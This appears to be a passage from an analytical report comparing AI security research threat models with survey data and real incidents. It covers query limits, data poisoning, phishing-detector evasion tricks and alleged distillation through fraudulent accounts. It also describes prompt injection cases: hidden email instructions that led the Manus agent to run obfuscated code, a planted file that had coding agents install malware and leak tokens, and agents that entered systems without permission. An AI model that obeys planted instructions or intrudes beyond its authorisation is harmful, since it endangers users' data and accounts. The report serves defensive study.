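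The shares also leave out some likely attackers. Because the survey grouped clients with employees, a system that only paying customers can query may count as closed to third parties. The dishonest shop that copies the payments company's classifier is a client, so the company's engineer could truthfully answer that third parties had no access. The survey relies on what practitioners know about their systems, and an intruder may find a way in that they don't know about.

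### How many queries?

An attacker with black-box access often has to try many slightly different inputs. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents allowing this many | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
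| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

The attacks in eight of the 11 evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents chose. The researchers conclude that papers concentrate on query budgets that are rare in practice. But these numbers are minimums, so the attacks also work on any system that allows more queries.

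An attack that needs 500 queries is certain to fit every system that allows at least 1,000, which covers 24.1% of respondents (7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6%). It may also fit some or all of the 4.8% whose systems allow 100 to 1,000, since their exact limits are unknown, for a total of up to 28.9%. An attack that needs only 50 queries is certain to fit that 28.9% and may also fit the 15.5% who allow fewer than 100, for a total of up to 44.4%.

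These totals count the 19.1% of respondents who didn't answer as allowing no queries. If their systems resembled everyone else's, between 30% and 36% of systems would allow enough queries for the 500-query attack, and between 36% and 55% would allow enough for the 50-query attack. If all the missing respondents allowed unlimited queries, the upper ends of those ranges would rise to 48% and 63.5%.

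The row for "none" is also doubtful, because the lowest answer to this question in the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10". Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe three groups of respondents who allowed fewer than 10 queries and together make up 26.3% of the sample. Only 15.5% are listed as allowing fewer than 100, so many of these respondents must be in the row for "none". Nine queries could be plenty for a fraudster who had already worked out the changes on another model.

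The respondents' estimates and the evasion papers' figures also count different things. Respondents estimated how many queries a third party could make during the whole time the model was available. The conference slides *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) give the evasion papers' figures as queries "per attack point", meaning for each input the attacker wants to change. A gang that wants to get 20 purchases past a classifier, at 500 queries each, needs 10,000 queries. Only the 16.7% of respondents who allow more than 100,000 queries or set no limit are certain to allow that many, though the share could be as high as 24.1%. The evasion papers therefore assume more access than the table suggests, at least for an attacker who wants to succeed more than once. Model-stealing papers count the queries for the whole attack, so they don't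 have this problem.

Queries can be risky for an attacker even when a system doesn't limit them. Even if the payments company has never capped the number of transactions its classifier will score, a thief risks losing a card on each trial. A company can also add a limit at any time, so the absence of one in 2023 is weak evidence that an attacker would find none today.

### How much of the training data?

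Poisoning research makes a similar assumption about how much training data an attacker can alter. Of the 16 poisoning papers in a review that Grosse and colleagues used, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Backdoor attacks need less altered data. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered between 10% and 30%, and 12 altered less than 10%.

Few respondents gave outsiders direct access to their training data, so the researchers looked at how much of the data came from public sources such as the internet, where an outsider might tamper with it before the company collected it. Thirty percent used no public data, and 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. At most 10.7% took between 10% and 30%, and at most 30.3% took more. Another 20.7% didn't answer.

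The range that most papers study was therefore the least common in the sample. This finding is an estimate, because the questionnaire had no option between 15% and 25%, and the next option, 25% to 50%, included the boundary used in the papers. Also, an attack that alters 20% of the data could in principle work on a company that takes 60% of its data from public sources, just as an attack that uses 500 queries works on a system that allows 10,000.

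A stronger reason to doubt the papers' assumption is that nobody controls all the public data a company collects. Suppose a company takes 60% of its training data, in equal amounts, from 100,000 web pages. An attacker who owns 50 of those pages can alter 0.03% of the training data, and would need more than 16,000 to alter 10%. The researchers cite a few papers that succeed with less than 3% of the data, which is closer to what an outsider might manage.

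Yet among respondents whose training data was closed to third parties, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, and 17% had taken more than half. An outsider who can't open a company's files may still be able to add to its training data by publishing a web page, review or product description. The survey didn't cover what checks companies run on public data before using it.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor without access to a company's training data, by publishing a backdoored model that the company then builds on. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others, and only about a quarter used no outside models. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers study a victim who fine-tunes somebody else's model. The 4.7% figure for backdoors leaves out this route because it covers only direct access to training data. Still, half of the sample was not necessarily exposed,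 because an attacker would have to get the company to choose the backdoored model, and most respondents probably got their models from well-known sources.

### What goes with tighter access?

Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between respondents' years of work in security, or in AI security, and what outsiders could access. This suggests that ignorance doesn't explain why some companies leave their models open. Respondents with more AI experience, and companies further along in using AI, did take less of their data from public sources.

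The survey found no link between expertise and access, but expertise could have a modest effect that the survey was too small to detect. The researchers ran 56 tests, so they required strong evidence for each one (a p-value below about 0.0009). With some 200 usable answers, that threshold would miss any correlation weaker than about 0.23, which was exactly the size of the weakest one they reported. Engineers also probably seldom decide who gets access. A company that sells predictions has to let customers request them, however much its staff know about attacks. The researchers likewise suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more.

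Over half of respondents also worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, far fewer than in the photographs that research models usually take, so an attacker would generally have to change each value by more. More than a third of respondents needed answers in real time, which would rule out many slow defences such as randomised smoothing.

### Rented models and open-weight models

Grosse and colleagues left out people who said they worked only with something like ChatGPT, so their figures can't describe companies that rent a language model and build software around it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied such companies between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks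 and towards projects that worked.

In 17 of the 20 interviewed cases, the team used a closed model, whose parameters stay with the provider. An outsider would have to steal the parameters before carrying out a white-box attack on such a model. The team using the model can't run one either, even to test its own product. White-box access is even less realistic for most of the interviewed teams than it was in the 2023 sample.

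The other three teams used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, either to cut the cost of heavy workloads or because regulations stopped them from sharing sensitive data. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can run a gradient-based attack on a private copy, without query limits or monitoring, before interacting with the company's system. A team that chooses an open-weight model to keep data away from a provider therefore also gives attackers more knowledge of the model.

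White-box access to an open-weight model often gives an attacker only gray-box access to the system that contains it. The attacker doesn't have the company's standing instructions to the model, the files the model searches or the filters around it, so a string of text that works on the downloaded model may fail on the finished product. Fine-tuning also changes the model's parameters, and one of the teams with an open model had fine-tuned it for infrastructure maintenance.

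Fourteen of the 20 teams interviewed used models without fine-tuning them, partly because they would have had to repeat the training whenever the provider released a new version. The samples are too different to say that fine-tuning has declined since 2023. But a company that does no training depends on the provider's training data, which it can't inspect for poisoning.

### Limits on language-model queries

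Anyone can open an account with a commercial chatbot, and providers often limit how much each account can use. An attacker who can open many accounts can get far more than one account's limit. In an extreme example, Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and trained their own models on the answers. Training on another model's answers is called distillation, and doing it without the owner's permission is a form of model stealing.

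The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would fall in the 100 to 1,000 row of the 2023 query table. A legitimate customer could easily send that many. A provider that looked only at individual accounts could believe it allowed each outsider a few hundred queries while one organisation was making millions. Some accounts were much more active than the average, since Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to a company that used hundreds of accounts, which is a mean of at least several thousand per account.

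According to Anthropic, the companies also got around a ban on commercial access from China by using services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the constraint on this kind of attacker is the chance of being detected, since patterns across accounts exposed the campaigns.

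The evidence comes from Anthropic, which says it was the victim, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. But the claims are relevant to whether attackers can make very large numbers of queries, an assumption that looked unrealistic in 2023. Attacks in ten of the 40 model-stealing papers needed more than 100,000 queries, and fewer than one respondent in five said that they allowed so many. Even the smallest alleged campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges. This many queries may be unrealistic for an attack on a hospital's in-house classifier but modest for a well-funded attack on a public language-model service.

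### Text written by strangers

None of the access questions in the 2023 survey covers prompt injection well. They concern who can reach the training data, parameters, inputs and outputs. An attacker may not need direct access to any of these, because an employee or a program will pass the malicious text to the model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the attack may work without any direct input from the user.

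Attack papers assume various kinds of access, and a way to put text into a model's input is among the easiest to find in practice. If the payments company restricted its support assistant to employees, an engineer filling in the 2023 questionnaire would probably answer that third parties can't query the model or see its outputs. But the assistant would still read customers' emails, so anyone with the company's email address could write part of its input. That person couldn't see the model's parameters or answers and might get only one attempt, as with the crafted email that extracted data from Microsoft's Copilot.

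It is less clear how many companies offer this access. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of deployed agents mainly served employees and 40% outside customers. Some interviewed teams chose to start with employees because mistakes do less harm inside the company and someone is there to correct them. Starting with employees reduces the number of outsiders who can type to the agent, but it doesn't change who wrote the documents the agent reads.

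A smaller group of respondents, apparently 29, told Pan and colleagues what kinds of data their agents handled.

| What the agent takes in | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Information from databases | 89.7% |
| Confidential or sensitive data | 69.0% |
| Live input from users | 65.5% |
| Other live signals | 51.7% |
| Stored public data | 34.5% |

If all 29 answered for every row, 20 systems retrieved confidential data and 19 took live input from users, so at least ten did both. The number that used both confidential and public data could be anywhere from one to ten. None of these categories shows how much of the text came from strangers. A user may be a trusted employee, public data may come from a checked source, and a private database may be full of customers' emails. So the 34.5% for public data isn't an estimate of how many agents are exposed to prompt injection.

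Agents that browse the web are the clearest case of deployed systems giving attackers the access that papers assume. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes web pages as an untrusted input to language models, because a site's owner, its contributors and attackers can all plant instructions there. The attacker doesn't need a relationship with the company that runs the agent, or even to know which company it is.

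Some people already use this access to plant instructions in web pages. Google searched an archive of public web pages for phrases typical of prompt injection. Each monthly snapshot in the archive holds two to three billion pages. A language model then sorted the results and people checked them. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, requests to leave a site alone or attempts to make an assistant recommend a business, and only a small number aimed to steal data. Detections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no total, so the rise may be from a low starting point. The archive misses most social media and, more importantly, the scan can't show whether any agent read or followed the instructions.

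An attacker who gets text into a model may still be unable to make it do damage. Six of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in a sandbox, a copy of the environment cut off from live systems. In the wider survey, 68% of deployed agents took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened. A read-only agent at the payments company couldn't issue a refund, whatever instructions an email contained, but it could still copy a confidential figure into a draft reply that an employee then sends.

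Another team gave its agent the same permissions as its user, which should prevent the agent from retrieving anything the user couldn't see. The team said this was still difficult to enforce, because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

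## What have real attackers done to AI systems?

Most known attackers have used methods that need little knowledge of the model. They have blurred logos, used fake or stolen accounts, exploited missing access controls and, more recently, planted instructions for AI agents to read. Public records contain little sign of gradient-based attacks, but these records are incomplete and especially likely to miss successful evasions.

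In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of its more than 1,600 reports, only two matched "evasion" and only six matched "adversarial machine learning". They found no evidence of a real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied three cases in more detail, because a journalist writing about a fooled filter might use neither search term.

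### A hundred phishing pages

A security company gave the researchers access to the logs of its phishing detector, which looks for web pages that imitate a real company to collect passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that finds forms for entering a user's details. It blocks or allows each page according to a score, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Phishers can't see the score. To find out whether a page had got through, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether the product blocked it.

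The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022. The researchers looked only at the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most, and found 9,174 pages that the detector had been unsure about. Two of them reviewed screenshots of about half of these pages, roughly 4,600, before they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Only about 2% of the pages they reviewed therefore looked like deliberate evasion. The detector had usually been unsure because a page looked unlike anything in its training data, often because of a new logo or a changing background.

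These are the tricks they found in the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Using several forms or images | 10 |
| Adding patterns to the background | 8 |
| Disguising "log in" and similar words | 6 |
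| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages used more than one trick. Several of the tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, which phishers have been doing for decades. One page used "Passwrd" in place of "Password". None of these tricks requires mathematics or access to the detector's parameters.

But the way the researchers chose the pages makes gradient-based attacks hard to find. An attacker who uses gradients usually wants the model to be confidently wrong. If a phisher managed that, the detector would allow the page and no analyst would see it. The changes might also be too small to notice in a screenshot, so the researchers could have discarded such a page as merely unfamiliar.

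Apruzzese and colleagues write that it is extremely difficult to tell whether an attacker made an evasive page by computing gradients or by making an educated guess, and that the only sure way would be to ask the attacker. In slides they presented in 2023, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, is therefore stronger than their evidence. They can show that simple tricks made a commercial detector's classifications uncertain, which gives phishers less reason to use a method that takes more effort.

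### Spam on Facebook

The second case describes how Facebook tries to stop spam, such as a pornographic picture posted with a link. A research paper might treat this as a contest between the spammer and one image classifier. Facebook has four layers of defence, and a spammer has to get past all of them:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It can block an attacker who sends many queries in a short time, as many black-box attacks do.
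2. The access layer checks whether the account has a legitimate right to post. It looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from that of normal users, such as acting unusually fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself. Deep-learning models such as nudity detectors do most of their work here.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and so learns little about how to improve the next attempt. The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it, Facebook may lower the number of actions the account can take. The same post can get different responses at different times, because another component decides whether to delete it, ban the user, make the user pass a test to prove they're human, or wait.

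The case is detailed because one of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. But it describes a defence and gives no figures for how often spammers get past each layer. Its main evidence about attackers is the statement that fake or compromised accounts carry out most malicious activity on Facebook. Taking over a trusted account gives an attacker an advantage that changing the picture would not.

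### Evasion as a contest

The third case is a 2021 competition organised by people who work in machine-learning security. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code so that it fooled seven detectors but still looked the same. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and an evasion counted if this fell below 0.1. The organisers ranked contestants first by the number of successful evasions and then by how few queries they used. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions.

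| Place | Queries | Queries per page | What is known of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 32 | Expertise in web pages, two people |
| 2 | 343 | 34 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | 61 | Expertise in web pages, one person |
| 4 | 9,982 | 998 | Probably automated |

According to the slides, the first and third teams relied only on their expertise. They needed fewer queries per page than the 100 to 1,000 per input used in most of the black-box evasion papers in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 comparison, although the tasks were different. The fourth team's average was at the top of that range.

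The winners had planned to copy the detectors by querying them heavily, but changed their minds when the public leaderboard showed that the team then in the lead had made only a few hundred queries. The rules rewarded making fewer queries, and so influenced their choice of method. The winners also waited to see what others did and sent their last submission on day 42, the final day, while the person in third place had finished on day 12. A phisher who wanted to start stealing passwords soon would probably prefer the third-place method, and one with little expertise might prefer the fourth-place method, which seems to have taken little human effort.

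Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. The contest is weaker evidence about criminals because most contestants were security enthusiasts and, unlike the phishers in the first case, could see the detectors' scores.

### How many organisations have been attacked?

Surveys of companies give answers between 3.6% and 77%, mostly because they ask about different things.

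In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, 24 people (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows or systems, eight of them more than four times. When asked to describe what had happened, only five (3.6% of the whole sample) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine answers were blank or too vague to classify.

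Even the five reported cases are doubtful. Two were image-recognition errors by self-driving cars, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third respondent described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. A fourth said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The fifth case came from a company whose partner employed people to label training data. These workers felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models. This is poisoning, but by insiders who needed no technical skill, so it could count as support both for research on poisoning and for practitioners' worries about staff and contractors.

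Some respondents mentioned other events later, when they explained how relevant each attack was to them. One had seen users test comments to learn what triggered a spam filter, then share their findings. This is black-box evasion done by hand, though the respondent gave it as an example of membership inference. Another described a model that got worse because one family of malware had become so common in the training data. The cause was a badly configured filter.

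At the other extreme, Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reports a 2024 survey by HiddenLayer in which 77% of companies said they had identified breaches of their AI in the past year. HiddenLayer sells security for AI, so it benefits from a high figure. It also describes attacks on AI very broadly, including getting a chatbot to produce harmful content and using AI components to deliver traditional malware. Respondents to the 2022 survey had to describe what had happened, so the researchers could remove the cryptocurrency miners. The published account of HiddenLayer's survey mentions no similar check.

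Its respondents were leaders in IT security and data science at companies with an average of 1,689 AI models in production. If each model had an independent 1 in 1,150 chance of being breached in a year, about 77% of companies with 1,689 models would have at least one breach. So the figure could be accurate even if a breach of any particular model were very rare. The survey's size is unclear. Carrier Management says it had 50 respondents, but 38 out of 50 is 76% and 39 is 78%, so either the sample was a different size or some people skipped the question.

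The annual study of data breaches by IBM, which sells security services, gives figures between these extremes. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, and IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20%. Neither figure is a share of all companies. *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* explains that the 2026 study covers 602 organisations that had experienced breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Including companies with no breach would lower the figure.

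| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning Security in Industry* | 139 practitioners | Any circumvention of AI systems, at any time | 17.3% |
| The same survey | The same practitioners | A description of an attack on machine learning | 3.6% |
| HiddenLayer, reported by Carrier Management | Security and data-science leaders | A breach of AI in the past year | 77% |
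| IBM, 2025 | Organisations in its breach study | A breach of AI models or applications | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations with a breach | A breach of AI models or applications | More than 20% |

IBM also found that 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). In about one in five cases, the attackers got in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. The 92% figure doesn't prove that weak access controls caused the incidents, because companies without an AI incident may have had equally weak controls.

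Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, reached a similar conclusion from individual cases. They built a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier and newly collected reports, and analysed the attackers' targets and goals, the causes and the possible remedies. Many of the incidents happened because someone had not followed established security or privacy practices. They suggest that access control may offer some protection against direct attacks on AI. They also complain that public accounts omit crucial information about the company and its AI, so nobody can properly investigate the attackers' motives.

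### Incidents up to 2026

Incident collections have grown a lot since then, but few count only attacks. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents by March 2026. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that journalists, users and researchers submit these incidents, which cover harms such as discrimination and misinformation as well as security problems.

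Lambros and Wilson (2026) gathered the largest collection of incidents devoted to language models, with 6,639 labelled entries, for *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help lead the OWASP list, and they compared the incidents with a vote by about 29 practitioners on 20 candidate risks. But 95% of the entries come from databases of software vulnerabilities and official security advisories. An entry there means that somebody reported a flaw, which may have been fixed before any criminal used it.

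Disclosure of sensitive information ranked near the top in both the vote and the incident data. The biggest disagreements were these:

| Risk | Rank in the vote | Rank in the incident data | Plausible range in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Poisoning of an agent's lasting memory | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Attacks through the interfaces that connect models to tools | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
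| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

Overall agreement between the experts' vote and the incident data was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The plausible range ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two may agree no better than chance. Lambros and Wilson still call the experts' ranking robust, because the order of the incident ranking didn't change when other language models relabelled the incidents. This shows that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on the labelling, but it isn't evidence that the experts are right.

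Three language models voted on a single label for each incident, so leaks caused by prompt injection may be counted only as leaks. For data and model poisoning, the collection was too one-sided to estimate how many cases the models had missed, so Lambros and Wilson placed that risk using the vote alone. We therefore can't tell from their data whether poisoning, the attack organisations feared most in 2020, is common.

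The 2023 Samsung case is still the usual example of a leak by staff. Akamai's *Prompt Leaking Risks and Prevention Guide*, a page from a security vendor, says that the employees also pasted internal meeting notes into ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine describes a typical leak as one where users accidentally enter personal details, financial data or credentials, and the model later exposes them to other users.

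Prompt injection is harder to assess because reports often mix what researchers have shown is possible with what criminals have done. OWASP (2025) says its round-up of incidents includes both documented exploits and research that uncovered weaknesses. Its round-up for the second quarter of 2026 also combines incidents with technical disclosures, in six cases involving coding tools, browser agents and other software connected to AI.

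Many of the cases in the news are demonstrations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes another demonstration, from October. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions to Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. Manus recognised the instructions as malicious and told the user. The researchers then wrote a harmless program in a rare style of JavaScript that uses very few different characters. Manus ran the program while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. A determined attacker could have exploited this flaw, but only the researchers are known to have done so. Manus's makers have since fixed it.

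There is also evidence of real attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Whoever put the text there evidently had criminal aims, as with some of the pages Google found in its scan of the web. The finding doesn't show that any agent sent a payment.

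TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case from October 2026 in which a firm called Forever Security found a malicious instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes and had a name that leads coding agents to treat a file as instructions. It told the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let anyone who has them use an account without its password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The firm could not establish how the file got there but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. When the firm repeated the attack, it worked on two widely used coding agents.

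That attack combined prompt injection with two older methods, credential theft and a supply-chain attack. The malware was a JavaScript package left over from a separate campaign two years earlier, and nobody had noticed it. The attackers didn't need a new kind of malware or any knowledge of the agent's parameters. If the payments company's programmers used such an agent, a stolen token might give an outsider the same access to the company's code as an employee.

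Attackers also use AI against targets that may have no AI of their own. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help find and exploit weaknesses. The breach exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. This is misuse of outputs in the broad sense used in the World Economic Forum's survey, but the attackers did not attack any models the agencies had.

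In several cases in 2026, AI agents were themselves the intruders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites reports from the UK's AI Security Institute and several leading developers about agents that got into real systems without permission, sometimes during security tests. These cases fit neither list well, because most threat models start with a human attacker.

### Why the record is misleading

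An attack enters the record only if somebody notices it and then reports it. As a rough formula,

observed rate = true rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting,

where the last term is the chance that somebody reports an attack once they have noticed it.

Suppose that in one year attackers evade the fraud classifiers of a group of payments companies 1,000 times, and the companies leak customer data 20 times. The companies recognise only 5% of the evasions as attacks on a model, because the rest look like ordinary missed fraud. They report 2% of those they recognise, since they gain nothing by telling other attackers what works, so 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 evasion goes on record. They notice 60% of the leaks and report 75% of those, partly because data-protection laws often require it, so 20 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 9 leaks go on record. Someone reading the record would think leaks were nine times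 as common as evasions, when evasions were 50 times as common.

Nobody can easily correct for this, because both chances are unknown. If the companies recognised 1% of evasions instead of 5%, the one reported evasion would represent 5,000 real ones.

Attacks on AI systems can go unnoticed or unreported. A phishing page that completely evades a detector never reaches the analysts, and queries meant to steal a model can look like a customer's normal use. In the 2022 survey, more than a third of the respondents who had encountered a circumvention gave no usable description of it, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality.

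Other biases make attacks look more common than they are. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise what they find on customers' computers. Collections that include researchers' demonstrations count attacks that harmed nobody, and accidental failures can be mistaken for attacks, as with the self-driving cars. When a kind of attack is new, it is also hard to tell why incidents are scarce. Lambros and Wilson think incidents of memory poisoning are scarce because the threat is new, but such incidents would also be scarce if few attackers found the method useful.

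### Which list does the record resemble?

The record of real attacks resembles the practitioners' list more than the researchers'. Leaks rank high in the incident data, and weak access controls, stolen accounts and ordinary software flaws keep appearing in accounts of how attackers got in. These were also the main concerns that practitioners described in their own words in 2022. The record gives much less support to the 2020 ranking, which put poisoning first. It also contains little about malicious insiders apart from the workers who sabotaged the labelling, although employers may prefer to handle such cases privately.

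Researchers were right that people would try to evade models, since phishers and spammers do it constantly, but the known methods are much cruder than the ones most papers study. The record offers some support for both practitioners' and researchers' views on prompt injection, but most of the evidence so far consists of demonstrations and attempts.

The match with practitioners' fears is also weaker evidence than it looks. Practitioners learn about attacks from their own logs and from the news, and incident databases draw on much the same sources. A kind of attack that nobody notices will be missing from both the practitioners' answers and the databases, and the two will still agree.

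## When practitioners dismiss an attack, are they mistaken?

Some practitioners who dismiss an attack have misunderstood it, but most give reasons that would justify the dismissal if they were true. A company can check some of these reasons, such as the claim that outsiders can't reach its training data. Others, such as the claim that nobody would bother to attack, are mostly guesses. Even someone who fully understands an attack may be right to spend nothing on it, because the defence can cost more than it saves.

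### The reasons they give

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, respondents explained each of their ratings in their own words. Two researchers labelled the explanations with codes. The table shows the main reasons for calling an attack irrelevant. It counts codes rather than people, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
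|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker couldn't reach the data or the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| The attack doesn't fit the way the company uses its model | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| No attacker would have enough reason to try | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| People or other defences would stop it | 10 | 4 | – | – |
| The data isn't sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |

Small differences in the table mean little because the two researchers did not fully agree on these replies. Their agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

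The easiest reason to check is that attackers lack access. One respondent wrote that "no one can access the training samples", and another that the training data came from clinical studies run by the organisation itself. A company can test such claims by listing everyone who can change the data, including contractors, and every outside source it uses. For poisoning, many of these respondents were probably right about direct access, since most companies in the 2023 survey kept outsiders away from their training data. However, many took some of that data from public sources.

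The same reason is weaker for evasion, because an attacker doesn't need to break into a company that accepts inputs from outside. One respondent dismissed evasion because the company had multi-factor logins, access controls, logging and encryption. None of these would stop a thief from altering a purchase, since the thief sends the payments company its input by buying something. Another respondent, who worked with podcasts, argued that an attacker would have to corrupt the copies held by several distributors. But whoever makes a podcast can alter it before any distributor receives it.

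In five replies about evasion, respondents talked about training data, which evasion doesn't touch. One wrote that "training data is usually high quality". The questionnaire may have caused some of this confusion. It described evasion as "altering test data", and many developers use "test data" for the examples they set aside to measure a model's accuracy. The question also came right after one about poisoning. But a second sentence explained that evasion means giving the trained model specially crafted inputs, so careful readers could have understood the question.

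Whether an attack fits a company's use of its model is partly a matter of fact. Some respondents said a stolen copy of their model would be worth little because they replaced the model so often. They could check this by measuring how quickly an old version loses accuracy. Another respondent dismissed model stealing because the model would run on customers' own devices, where an attacker could get it anyway. That may be a good reason not to worry about theft through queries, but it also means attackers could have the parameters they need for white-box evasion.

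Doubts about the attacker are the hardest to check. One respondent wrote about poisoning, "We do not think any actor would be sufficiently motivated to attempt it". A company can estimate what an attacker would gain, but it can't list everyone who might want to harm it. It also can't rely on never having noticed an attack, because successful evasions can look like ordinary mistakes. But these doubts account for only 21 of the codes in the table, compared with 35 for lack of access and 42 for a poor fit with the company's use.

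The respondents who took attacks seriously didn't always have better reasons. Among those who called poisoning relevant, the most common explanation (10 codes) was that it mattered in their own application. One of them used AI for security and thought tampering with its training data would be among the best ways to get past it. But nine replies gave no argument. Five said the attacker was credible, four feared wrong decisions, three mentioned financial loss, and three mentioned bias. Only three said they had encountered poisoning.

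### Does concern rise with knowledge?

The 40 survey respondents who had taken a lecture or an intense course on adversarial machine learning worried more about attacks than the 99 who had not, as we would expect if people dismissed attacks out of ignorance. The table shows how relevant each group rated the attacks on average.

| Threat | Had taken a course | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 |
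| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| Invented threat (training data that deletes the model) | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The differences were statistically significant for all five real attacks but not for the invented threat (p = 0.33). This counts against the idea that a course makes people worry about everything. However, a course teaches the five real attacks and not the invented one, so it could make people more worried about those five without making them better at judging whether one will happen.

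Some respondents were highly concerned about the invented threat, although the paper doesn't report how many. They may have been thinking of an ordinary software flaw, since a malicious file can sometimes take over the program that opens it. But their answers show that a short, confident description can persuade people that a threat is real, and such people may overrate real attacks too.

Part of the gap between the two groups may also come from the scoring, since replies such as "I don't understand" apparently lowered the averages, and people who hadn't taken a course are more likely to give them. Their ratings also varied more than those of people who had (the standard deviation for evasion was 1.67, compared with 1.22), which fits with more of them giving no real rating. People who don't understand an attack have a blind spot, but they haven't weighed the attack and dismissed it.

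The cause could also run the other way. The researchers call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people who are already worried have a reason to learn more. A person's job could also explain both their knowledge and their concern. Someone at a security company is more likely to study attacks and more likely to face attackers, so their concern could be justified even if people elsewhere aren't overlooking a threat.

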